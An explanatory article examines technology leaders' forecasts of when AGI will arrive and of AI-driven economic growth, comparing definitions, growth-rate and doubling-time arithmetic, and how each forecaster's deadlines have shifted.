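# Technology leaders' forecasts of artificial general intelligence and rapid economic growth

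## AGI, growth rates and doubling times

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a hypothetical AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Several companies say they want to build one, and their leaders often publicly predict when they will succeed. Some also expect AGI to make the economy grow many times faster. In a 2026 post, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, recommended "pricing in economic doublings into your mental models of the 2030s", and Elon Musk endorsed the post. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) quote it in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* as an example of the forecasts of growth above 10% a year that are common among AI insiders.

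Forecasts of AGI and rapid economic growth are hard to interpret. AGI has no agreed definition, and although economic growth has one, a figure of 10% can describe a single quarter, a full year or a lasting change in the growth rate.

### What counts as AGI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defined AGI in its 2018 charter. Shane Legg, who co-founded the laboratory that is now Google DeepMind, helped to popularise the term in the early 2000s. He offered a definition in a talk, *System Two Safety* (2023), and repeated it almost word for word in a podcast episode, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), where he also called it "minimal AGI". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes about "powerful AI" instead. His *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) restates a list of six properties from an earlier essay. Musk, who runs Tesla, SpaceX and the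 AI company xAI, gave a definition in passing in an April 2024 interview, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tesla’s Musk predicts AI will be smarter than the smartest human* (2024). The best-known surveys of AI researchers ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which is a different threshold again.

| Term and user | Definition | Compared with | How much it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
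| AGI, OpenAI | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | People at work | Most valuable work |
| Minimal AGI, Legg | Can "at least do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do" | A typical person | Every ordinary cognitive task |
| Powerful AI, Amodei | "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", plus five practical properties | The best specialists | Most fields |
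| AGI, Musk | "smarter than the smartest human" | The smartest person | Not stated |
| High-level machine intelligence, expert surveys | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Workers | Every task, physical ones included |

Amodei's other five properties concern the system's capacity for work more than its intelligence. It has no body, but it can use whatever a remote worker can use, from email to laboratory equipment connected to a computer. It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks. Its makers can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

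OpenAI has also varied its wording. Another of its pages, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans", which omits the reference to valuable work. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles that put less emphasis on AGI, according to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

AGI forecasts can differ by years solely because they define the term differently. Legg separates minimal AGI from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including inventing new physics and writing great symphonies. He places superintelligence beyond full AGI, but says he has found serious problems with every definition of it he has tried. He sees a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of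 "minimal AGI"*. Legg says he often meets people whose dates are far from his own, finds that they define AGI differently, and in some cases agrees with them about what will happen.

A system with uneven abilities, such as Google's Gemini, can be far above people on one definition and short of them on another, and further testing won't settle which definition is right. In the 2025 podcast, Legg said that current systems speak something like 150 languages, which no person can do, and have information about the small New Zealand town where he grew up. Someone who takes "smarter than the smartest human" to mean breadth of knowledge could say that Gemini met that standard some time ago. But it would have failed Legg's definition, which looks less demanding, because systems at the time were poor at learning a job over an extended period and had trouble counting the lines that leave one point in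 a diagram. Legg saw no fundamental obstacle to fixing these faults, and some of them may have been fixed since.

Different definitions of AGI may partly explain a disagreement that Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos. Altman, who was not there, had said that the world was already beginning to slip past human-level AGI towards superintelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade and thought that "one or two more breakthroughs" might still be necessary. He said that AI still lacked the ability to learn from a few examples and to learn continuously, and that it needed better long-term memory, reasoning and planning. The two men were looking at much the same systems, though they may also disagree about what those systems can do.

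Legg observes that some people define AGI by how much it transforms society, including its effect on economic growth. "AGI will bring rapid growth" is then true by definition, and no evidence could count against it. OpenAI's definition comes fairly close to this by measuring the machine against valuable work. It still leaves a gap between AGI and growth, since a system might be able to do most jobs for years before firms reorganized to use it.

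### Real GDP, annualised rates and levels

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services an economy produces in a period. Real GDP is GDP with price changes removed. If spending rises by 6% and prices by 2%, real GDP has grown by about 4%. Growth forecasts are almost always for real GDP, but forecasters do not always specify whether they mean total GDP or GDP per person. The growth rates of the two differ by the rate of population growth.

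Statisticians can easily remove price changes from GDP when people keep buying the same things, but a new product has no earlier price to compare. The economist Phil Trammell, in an interview with the research institute Epoch AI, goes so far as to say that real GDP "is not a quantity". Statisticians compare neighbouring years and chain the results, which works reasonably well when few products are new in any one year. If half of what people bought in 2040 did not exist in 2030, "the economy has doubled" would no longer have one exact meaning. Moll and Imas point out that GDP may also not fully measure how much better off AI makes people.

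The United States reports quarterly growth at an annualised rate, which is the growth a full year would bring if every quarter matched this one. For quarterly growth q, the annualised rate is (1 + q)⁴ − 1, so quarterly growth of 1% becomes 4.1%. The conversion magnifies swings. If an economy shrinks by 5% in one quarter and grows by 5% in the next, its annualised growth rate in the second quarter is 21.6%, even though the economy is slightly smaller than when it started.

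In December 2025, Musk forecast double-digit US growth within 18 months, Sri (2025) reported in *World’s Richest Person Elon Musk Sees Double-Digit US Growth Within 18 Months*. Official data had just shown the economy growing at its fastest pace in two years. Output would have to rise by about 2.4% in one quarter if a single annualised quarter counts, or in each of four consecutive quarters if he meant growth over a full year.

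Economists also distinguish a level effect from a growth effect. In a level effect, AI makes the economy permanently larger but raises its growth rate only temporarily. Suppose an economy grows at 2% a year, and over five years AI makes it 10% larger than it would otherwise have been. Growth runs at about 4% for those five years and then returns to 2%. In a growth effect, AI raises the growth rate permanently, for example from 2% to 3%. The gain takes nearly ten years to reach 10%, but after fifty years the economy is 63% larger than it would have been, and the gap is still widening. A few years of data are not enough to distinguish the two effects, since both begin with growth above the old rate.

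News coverage often confuses the level of GDP with its growth rate. In 2026 Anthropic's economists published three scenarios for the US economy. In the most extreme, according to Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?*, GDP in 2030 is $44.4 trillion at 2025 prices, which is 32.4% above its level in a world without AI, and the annual growth rate reaches 15%. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* describes the rise from $30 trillion to $44 trillion as nearly a doubling, but it is an increase of 47%, or about 8% a year over five years.

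### How long an economy takes to double

At a constant growth rate g, an economy is (1 + g) times its starting size after one year and (1 + g)ᵀ times its starting size after T years. It has doubled when

(1 + g)ᵀ = 2.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives T × ln(1 + g) = ln 2, and so

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g).

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.3 |
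| 4% | 17.7 | 1.8 |
| 7.2% | 10 | 2.8 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |
| 100% | 1 | 32,768 |

The first row is roughly where rich countries are. Output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Its research on the subject uses "explosive growth" for anything above 30% a year. World output has grown faster than 2%, partly because the population has grown. Open Philanthropy notes that output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which works out at about 3.7% a year.

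For small growth rates, ln(1 + g) is close to g, so people estimate the doubling time in years by dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate. This shortcut fails at high rates. At 100% annual growth, it gives about eight months instead of a year. Accounts of Anthropic's extreme scenario pair 15% growth with a doubling every four and a half years, probably because of a related shortcut. If growth compounds continuously, the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.15, or 4.6 years; with 15% growth from one year to the next, it is 5.0 years.

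In the phrase that Moll and Imas quote, Douglas doesn't specify how long each doubling would take. They take him to mean a doubling every year, or 100% annual growth. But two doublings in the decade would be enough to justify the plural, and that requires growth of only about 15% a year. Three would require 23%. All of these rates are far above what any rich country has experienced, but the economy of 2040 would be four times the size of 2030's at 15% growth and about a thousand times the size at 100%.

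Moll and Imas recommend starting from the last column of such a table, by asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. An economy that is twice as rich in 15 years has grown by 4.7% a year, more than double the usual pace. One that grows by 16.6% a year is ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. The formula also assumes that the faster rate starts at once. If growth stays at 2% for the first five of those 15 years, doubling by the end requires about 6.1% a year for the remaining ten.

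### Four kinds of statement

Remarks about AGI and growth take several grammatical forms, and some are much easier to check than others. "Resolution criteria" are the conditions forecasters set in advance for judging a forecast right or wrong.

Grading a dated prediction requires a defined event, a deadline and a way to tell whether the event occurred. Growth predictions are easier to grade than predictions of AGI because government statisticians publish the figures. The forecaster must still specify the country, total or per-person output, the quarter or year, and whether the first or a revised estimate counts. Moll and Imas specify much of this in their bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Musk said in 2024 that AI smarter than the smartest human would come "probably next year, within two years", but he gave no test for whether it had arrived.

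Legg has proposed a two-stage test for his definition of minimal AGI. First, the AI attempts perhaps thousands of cognitive tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team of people, who may examine its inner workings, spends a month or more looking for any ordinary cognitive task that it cannot do. If they find none, Legg would say that for practical purposes minimal AGI has arrived. People could still disagree about who should pick the tasks and what counts as "typical", but the test would make the source of their disagreement clear.

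Legg's even odds on minimal AGI by 2028 and the odds Hassabis gave in Davos are probabilities, and they also need resolution criteria. "Within the decade", for example, could mean by 2030 or by 2036. Even with perfect criteria, a single 50% forecast is equally compatible with the event happening or not happening. Judging a forecaster's calibration takes many forecasts from the same person, to see whether the things they called 50% likely happened about half the time.

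Claims that something could happen are weaker still. Amodei writes that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away" and also that it could be considerably further off, so no arrival date would contradict him. He adds that there is a "decent chance" of the early date and a "very strong chance" of arrival within the next few years. This is more informative, but it can't be scored without knowing what probability he means by "decent". Speakers also move from a possibility to a prediction within a sentence. According to Lokmat Times' *Elon Musk forecasts AI will be smarter than all of humanity collectively*, Musk said at Davos in January 2026 that AI smarter than any human "might" exist by the end of the year, and then that he would say no later than the next. Only the second claim is a prediction that could prove wrong, with a deadline at the end of 2027.

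A conditional scenario describes what would follow if certain assumptions held. Anthropic's $44.4 trillion figure comes from such a scenario, and the company stresses that its scenarios are simulations, not forecasts, according to Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?*. The extreme case assumes that AI becomes more productive than people at most knowledge work, does nearly all of it without supervision, and creates hardly any new knowledge work for people. Anthropic thinks this would probably require AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, along with very rapid adoption by business. If GDP in 2030 turns out to be $34 trillion and none of this has happened, the scenario remains untested. A grader therefore has to check the assumptions first, and can count a wrong growth figure against the model only if they came true.

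People tend to drop the condition when they repeat the figure. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, included it when he presented the figure at the 2026 annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok, saying that AI would have to spread through the economy in the coming year. The News International wrote in its headline that the model "forecasts" the result. Clark himself slightly blurred the difference between a conditional result and a forecast when he conceded that $44 trillion sounded far-fetched and added that it followed from "the technology continuing to get better". He plainly expects continued improvement, which is a much weaker condition than the ones the economists wrote into the model.

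## What technology leaders have said about when AGI will arrive

At the start of December 2026, most of the still-future dates that heads of AI companies had given for AGI fell between the end of that month and 2030. Elon Musk had pushed his date back by nearly a year for every year that passed. Sam Altman had moved his closer, though he had also loosened his definition of AGI. Shane Legg and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had each kept almost the same year for more than a decade.

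### Elon Musk

Musk has forecast when AI will become smarter than any one person and when it will become smarter than all people combined. According to sia.ru's *Маск*, he predicted in 2020 that AI would become vastly smarter than people in less than five years, and he later expected AGI by 2029. In March 2024 he posted that AI would probably overtake any single person in 2025 and everyone together by 2029. *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), quotes an April 2024 interview in which Musk gave much the same dates. He expected AI to be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year" and AI in total to "probably exceed all humans in 5 years".

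In January 2026 he told the podcast *Moonshots* that he was "confident that by 2030 AI will exceed the intelligence of all humans combined". According to Fortune's paraphrase, he also expected AGI in 2026. At Davos later that month, he said it could take until the end of 2027.

Reports of Musk's July 2026 interview with the editor of The Economist differ on which event he predicted. Ingham's *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (2026) does not mention humanity as a whole. *Elon Musk* (2026), in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, reports that he expects AI to exceed the total intelligence of humanity, including knowledge, behaviour and culture, in roughly five years. The Hungarian version is more likely to be right. If Musk meant AI smarter than one person, he would have moved that forecast from 2026 to 2031 within six months, then brought it forward again in August.

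On 31 August Musk posted that by the end of 2027 AI would do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level". Marcus considers this the April 2024 forecast with the date quietly moved from 2025 to 2027. He offered to bet Musk a million dollars on each forecast and got no reply. But the newer forecast is more demanding about digital work, since it covers every task, and it leaves out physical work. Musk had been bolder about physical work in January, when he forecast that by 2030 Tesla's Optimus robots would include more great surgeons than there are human surgeons on Earth.

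On 22 November, Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had worked out with the company's AI model Claude. Musk did not name the model he meant or offer evidence in the post, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026).

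Nobody had checked the proof by 23 November, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). Four days later, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) described it as machine-verified, meaning that software had checked its steps. The same article says that human researchers still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies, and Alpöge says that he guided Claude through the proof before it began to leave him "in awe". A correct proof would be very strong evidence of AI's ability in mathematics, but much weaker evidence that AI can do "anything digital", which Musk had predicted it would do within another year.

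If superintelligence has arrived, so has AGI, and Musk can say that his January forecast came true. But he never set a test, so he would be judging his own forecast. At the end of November he responded to a leaked investor letter by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a hedge fund. According to sia.ru, Musk agreed that AI and robots would far surpass every kind of human activity. He added that exact timing matters enormously for investment decisions, but gave no new date.

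Other insiders also described superintelligence as imminent that autumn. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on the day of Musk's post that it was coming soon and that humanity's response over the next year would be decisive, but he gave no date. In October, Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, thought it could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). That would put it between October 2027 and April 2028.

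### Sam Altman and OpenAI

In a September 2024 essay, Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand days" (Fortune, 2025). Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. In a January 2025 blog post, he wrote that he was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (Fortune, 2025; wording from Futurism). Neither statement sets a deadline. He was more specific in a Bloomberg interview the same month, when he said he expected AGI during Donald Trump's presidential term, which ends in January 2029. According to Keegan (2025), in *Altman*, he admitted in the interview that he had changed his criteria for AGI.

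Later in 2025 Altman tried to avoid the term "AGI", which he told CNBC in August was "not a super useful term". In an interview with the German newspaper Die Welt, he said he would be very surprised if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do", according to Fortune (2025). Read literally, this is a standard that chess programs met decades ago. In October he set a narrower goal, a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He said OpenAI would define what that meant "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025). This is probably the most useful of his dates, because people outside OpenAI can at least ask what its researchers still do themselves.

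In 2026 Altman began using the term "AGI" again. He told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it", but a few days later called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. He said AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs, though probably no big one. In August he gave his shortest timeline so far, telling Heath (2026) in an interview for TIME's *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* that OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI before the end of the year.

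Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, told TIME that the company was about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) notes that there is no scale for measuring this. The figure also isn't a probability, and it doesn't imply a date unless one knows how long the remaining 20% will take.

Altman based his hopes on Astra, OpenAI's next generation of models. In a demonstration for TIME, 16 AI agents divided up a research-level mathematical problem and assembled a possible proof. He expected Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). He also told Heath that a year earlier he had not thought the world was on a "short-term trajectory to superintelligence", but now "I think it may happen". Marcus dismisses this as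 hype and recalls that in 2025 Altman said GPT-5 had the abilities of someone with a PhD. Altman's two remarks are compatible, because a system with those abilities would still be well short of superintelligence. The later remark also fits the timeline of thousands of days in the 2024 essay.

Altman's August deadline depends entirely on his own judgement. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* (2026) documents OpenAI's earlier moves in this direction. The company's charter ties AGI to economically valuable work. A 2023 contract with Microsoft reportedly tied it to systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profit, and OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments were to stop once it reached AGI. In April 2026 the companies amended the deal so that the payments run through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September,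 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". He described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." In the spring he had still placed AGI in the future, saying of text models that "it is going to go to AGI" (Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*).

The charter's definition has not changed, and OpenAI did not show at the launch that Astra meets it. The launch materials did not include results from GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. A high GDPval score would not have shown that Astra meets the definition, because the tasks are much shorter than jobs, but it would have been more relevant than the mathematics, puzzle and hacking scores that OpenAI published.

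Altman gave no AGI date at Amazon's re:Invent conference on 1 December, 30 days before his end-of-year deadline. He said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, and that by the end of 2027 people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed", according to Business Standard (2026). TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026) words the talk somewhat differently but includes both claims.

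### Dario Amodei

Amodei has kept the same definition throughout. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. At Davos in January 2025, he said AI might be better than people at almost everything by 2027, and he did not expect it to take much longer. A year later, he wrote in an essay that powerful AI could be "1–2 years away", which moved his early date to 2027 or the start of 2028.

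In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, Amodei (2026) calls powerful AI "likely" if the scaling laws, which relate a model's abilities to the computing power used to train it, "continue for only a year or two longer". That would be mid-2027 to mid-2028, about five months later than the dates in the January essay, but "likely" is a stronger claim than "could be". If powerful AI has not arrived by the summer of 2028, he can be right only if the scaling laws have stopped holding.

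Amodei has since argued for delaying powerful AI. In September 2026 he wrote that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability", which he wants companies to spend making AI safe (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). Altman told Axios that month that progress on alignment and safety would set OpenAI's pace from then on. If powerful AI arrives late because companies held it back, Amodei's forecast will have missed its date, but not because he misjudged the technology.

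### Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg

Hassabis has long pointed to about 2030. In March 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. At Davos in January 2026 he gave a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, which is compatible with this range. By July 2026 he was saying "a few short years", which would mean 2029 or 2030 if a few is three or four. The early end of his range has hardly moved, but he no longer seems to give much weight to the later years.

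In September 2026, Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika of Google launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays on AGI. According to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, their opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. They acknowledge that current systems still fail at some basic tasks but write, "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". Their definition is stricter than Legg's definition of minimal AGI. Legg told the Financial Times at the time that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. Two weeks earlier, Brockman had said he personally thought OpenAI had achieved it.

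Legg had given even odds of AGI by 2028 since about 2011. On 25 November 2026 he raised his estimate to 65% before 2028. The new deadline may also be up to a year earlier than the old one. It leaves about 13 months for a system to appear that could pass his proposed test.

Legg could consistently hold the same odds for 15 years only by revising his view of the technology. Suppose that in 2011 he had given AGI a 30% chance of arriving before 2026, a 20% chance of arriving from 2026 to 2028, and a 50% chance of arriving later or never. Once 2026 came without AGI, the chance of arrival by 2028 would have been 20 out of the remaining 70, or 29%. To say 50% again, he would have needed to see faster progress than he had expected. His forecast alone doesn't show whether he reasoned this way or just kept a number he liked.

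### Ray Kurzweil, Jensen Huang and Masayoshi Son

Kurzweil first predicted in a 1999 book that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a judge tries to tell a computer from a person through written conversation. The date was radical at the time. He repeated it in a 2024 book and still hadn't changed it by late 2026, when it was later than Legg's and Amodei's dates.

Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said in March 2024 that AGI, defined as AI that can pass every kind of human test, would arrive by 2029. Two years later, on Lex Fridman's podcast, he said it was already here. Fridman had proposed a different test, an AI that can start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang thought an AI might do this with a simple, briefly popular app, but that a large number of such agents would have no chance of building Nvidia. He declared that AGI had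 arrived about three years before his original deadline, but he was using a different test and chose an easy interpretation of it.

Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, said in October 2023 that he expected AGI within ten years, and described it as ten times as intelligent as all of humanity together. He expected "artificial superintelligence", 10,000 times as intelligent as people, in 20 years. By October 2024 he had brought his forecast for superintelligence forward by eight years, to 2035. His dates are precise, but they can't be checked because nobody has a way of measuring intelligence in multiples of a person's.

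### Yann LeCun and Andrej Karpathy

LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said in March 2024 that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. That October he said it would take years, and perhaps a decade. He gave no date in his reply to Musk's November 2026 post, but indicated what he would want to see first. He wrote in the reply, which NDTV reprints, that we "still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", meaning cars that drive themselves in all conditions. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, and that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without prior training.

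Other users objected that a 17-year-old has already had 17 years of training and that driverless cars carry paying passengers. The first objection has some merit, since a learner driver already has years of experience of how things move. The second doesn't meet LeCun's standard, which is driving anywhere, in any conditions. LeCun's examples are good evidence against the claim that superintelligence has arrived in every field, but they don't apply to Musk's August forecast, which excluded physical work. Musk could be right about digital tasks by the end of 2027 even if LeCun is also right about robots.

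Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI and later led Tesla's self-driving software team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still about a decade away. He was using something close to OpenAI's definition, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He said current systems lacked, among other things, the ability to keep learning on the job and to use a computer reliably. He considered his timeline five to ten times longer than the ones he heard at AI parties in San Francisco, but still optimistic by AI skeptics' standards.

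Some of Karpathy's obstacles may have shrunk since. In the TIME demonstration, Astra moved between several computer programs faster than a person would, according to Altman, though a company's own demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. Karpathy's ten-year forecast was also close to the industry mainstream at the time. It ends in 2035, as does the range that Hassabis gave in March 2025. The Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates is more sceptical about such forecasts. According to Fortune, he thinks AI is moving too fast for any expert to know whether it will replace workers in one year or in ten.

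### How fast the deadlines move

A simple way to compare revisions is to divide the change in the deadline by the time between the two statements:

slippage = (new deadline − old deadline) / (time between statements).

A forecaster who always names the same year has a slippage of 0. One who always expects AGI to be two years away has a slippage of 1, because the predicted date moves one year later each year. A negative slippage means the predicted date has moved earlier.

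Musk pushed his deadline for AI smarter than any one person 24 months later over the roughly 29 months between April 2024 and August 2026. Ignoring a change in his wording, that is a slippage of about 0.8 months for each month that passed. In April 2024 he also said that AI smarter than all people combined was five years away. In July 2026, after more than two years of very rapid progress, he still said it was about five years away, a slippage of 1.

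Amodei's slippage between January and June 2026 is also 1, but this means little because "a year or two" is too vague to show a five-month change. From October 2024 to June 2026, his earliest date moved from some point in 2026 to mid-2027, a slippage of between 0.3 and 0.9. Altman's slippage between January 2025 and August 2026 is about −1.3 if the end of Trump's term counts as his first deadline. That overstates the change, since 2026 also falls within the term.

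A slippage of 1 does not always indicate a mistake. Someone who thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving each year will consistently expect it to be the same number of years away until it arrives. But this defence doesn't work for Musk or Amodei, who both argue from steady exponential trends. If a trend stays on course toward a fixed level, the date it is expected to reach that level should not change.

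The table gives each person's latest date for the threshold shown, with the month of the statement in brackets. It omits Musk's November 2026 claim that superintelligence has arrived, because he gave no test for it.

| Person | Threshold | Earlier date | Latest date | Stated confidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Smarter than any one person; now, superhuman at anything digital | End of 2025 (April 2024) | End of 2027 (August 2026) | None | 2 years later, new wording |
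| Musk | Smarter than all people combined | About 2029 (April 2024) | About 2031 (July 2026) | "Confident" of 2030 in January 2026 | About 2 years later |
| Altman | AGI, in his own judgement | By January 2029 (January 2025) | End of 2026 (August 2026) | None | Up to 2 years earlier, looser definition |
| Amodei | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest (October 2024) | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 (June 2026) | "Likely" if scaling laws hold | Earliest date 6 to 17 months later |
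| Hassabis | AGI | 2030 to 2035 (March 2025) | "A few short years" (July 2026) | 50% "within the decade" in January 2026 | Later years dropped |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | By 2028 (about 2011) | Before 2028 (November 2026) | From 50% to 65% | Slightly earlier |
| Kurzweil | Passing the Turing test | 2029 (1999) | 2029 (2024) | None | None |
| Huang | Passing human tests; then, starting a billion-dollar company | By 2029 (March 2024) | Already here (March 2026) | None | 3 years earlier, new test |
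| Son | 10,000 times human intelligence | About 2043 (October 2023) | 2035 (October 2024) | None | 8 years earlier |
| LeCun | Human-level AI | 2034 or later (March 2024) | Years, perhaps a decade (October 2024) | None | Somewhat earlier |
| Karpathy | Any economically valuable task | None | About 2035 (October 2025) | None | Not applicable |

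## What technology leaders have said about economic growth

Technology leaders' growth forecasts run from about 2% a year, the usual rate in rich countries, to 100%. Musk alone covered most of that range between December 2025 and September 2026. Many of the forecasts give a multiple and a deadline instead of a growth rate. If an economy becomes M times as large in T years, its average annual growth rate is

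g = M^(1/T) − 1.

For a tenfold increase in ten years, this is 10^(1/10) − 1, or 25.9% a year, at which an economy doubles every 3.0 years.

### Elon Musk

| Date | Forecast | Economy | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 December 2025 | Double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months | Not stated | 10% or more | 7.3 years or less |
| 24 December 2025 | Triple-digit growth possible in about five years | Not stated | 100% or more | 1 year or less |
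| March 2026 | Ten times as large in ten years | World | 26% | 3.0 years |
| 2 September 2026 | AI adds 20% to 30% | World | No rate given | None |
| 9 September 2026 | More than doubles in under ten years | World | Above 7.2% | Under 10 years |
| 18 September 2026 | Growth of about 4% in 2027 | United States | 4% | 17.7 years |
| 30 September 2026 | Growth above 3.3% in 2027 | United States | Above 3.3% | Under 21.3 years |
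| Published 24 October 2026 | Probably twice as large in five to seven years | World | 10.4% to 14.9% | 5 to 7 years |

Musk wrote in a December 2025 post that double-digit growth "is coming", but that triple-digit growth is "possible" only if "applied intelligence is proxy for economic growth", which he thinks it should be. The post, which the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog reprints, does not name a country, but both ForkLog and Asianet Newsable took it to be about the United States.

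Elon Musk gave no growth figures when The Economist's editor pressed him in July 2026 on how AI would transform the economy. According to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026), he predicted an age of abundance within ten years, in which money wouldn't matter and people would have whatever they needed or wanted. This prediction can't be converted into a growth rate, because GDP would lose most of its meaning if money didn't matter.

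On 2 September, speaking by video link to a G20 meeting in North Carolina, he estimated that AI would make the world economy 20% to 30% larger, or $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year in extra output, according to NDTV Profit. This would be a one-time increase in the level of output, so its effect on annual growth depends on how long it takes. It would add 1.8 to 2.7 percentage points to growth each year if spread over ten years, and 3.7 to 5.4 points if spread over five.

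Musk has repeated the 20% to 30% estimate at least twice. He gave it in a podcast on 20 October, according to The News International's *Elon Musk discusses AI, robots, and a million-times-larger economy in new podcast*. An economy a million times larger would require about 20 doublings, and the article doesn't say when Musk expects it. On 7 November, CafeF's *Tỷ phú Elon Musk khẳng định AI sẽ bùng nổ quy mô* reported that he also gave the estimate in an interview with the investor Ron Baron, this time putting the gain at $25 trillion.

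A week after the G20 meeting, Musk posted that "AI+robots will more than double the global economy in less than 10 years". World output has been growing by about 3% a year, which would make it 34% larger in ten years without AI. If AI added another 20% to 30%, it would be 61% to 75% larger. Robots would then have to add only 14% to 24% to complete the doubling, far less than one would expect from the billion humanoid robots he has forecast. He may instead have meant that the economy will be twice as large as it would have been without AI and robots, which would take growth of about 10.4% a year.

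Elon Musk's forecasts for 2027 are the easiest to check because they are for a specific country and year. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026) reprints his post of 18 September, in which he guessed that AI would roughly double US growth, from about 2% to about 4%, and added, "Maybe even more." The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026) misquotes him as saying that AI "could" double growth, which is a much weaker claim. The same article gives the Federal Reserve's median projection for 2027, published two days before Musk's post, as 2.4%.

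On 30 September David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, posted that US growth in the second quarter of 2026 had been revised up to 2.2% from a first estimate of 1.5%. Musk replied that growth in 2027 would be ">50% higher than 2026, so >3.3%", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk calls for GDP growth above 3.3% next year* (2026). He apparently multiplied 2.2% by 1.5, treating one quarter's annualised rate as the rate for all of 2026. If full-year growth turns out to be 1.8%, his forecast will contain two different thresholds, 2.7% (50% higher than 2026) and 3.3%.

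### Which of Musk's forecasts can be true together

The earlier forecast of 4% growth in 2027 is compatible with the later forecast of growth above 3.3%. If growth is 3.4%, however, the later forecast will be right and the earlier one somewhat too high. The forecast that the world economy will double in five to seven years is also compatible with the forecast that it will double in under ten. The level effect is compatible with either doubling if robots or ordinary growth supply the rest of the increase.

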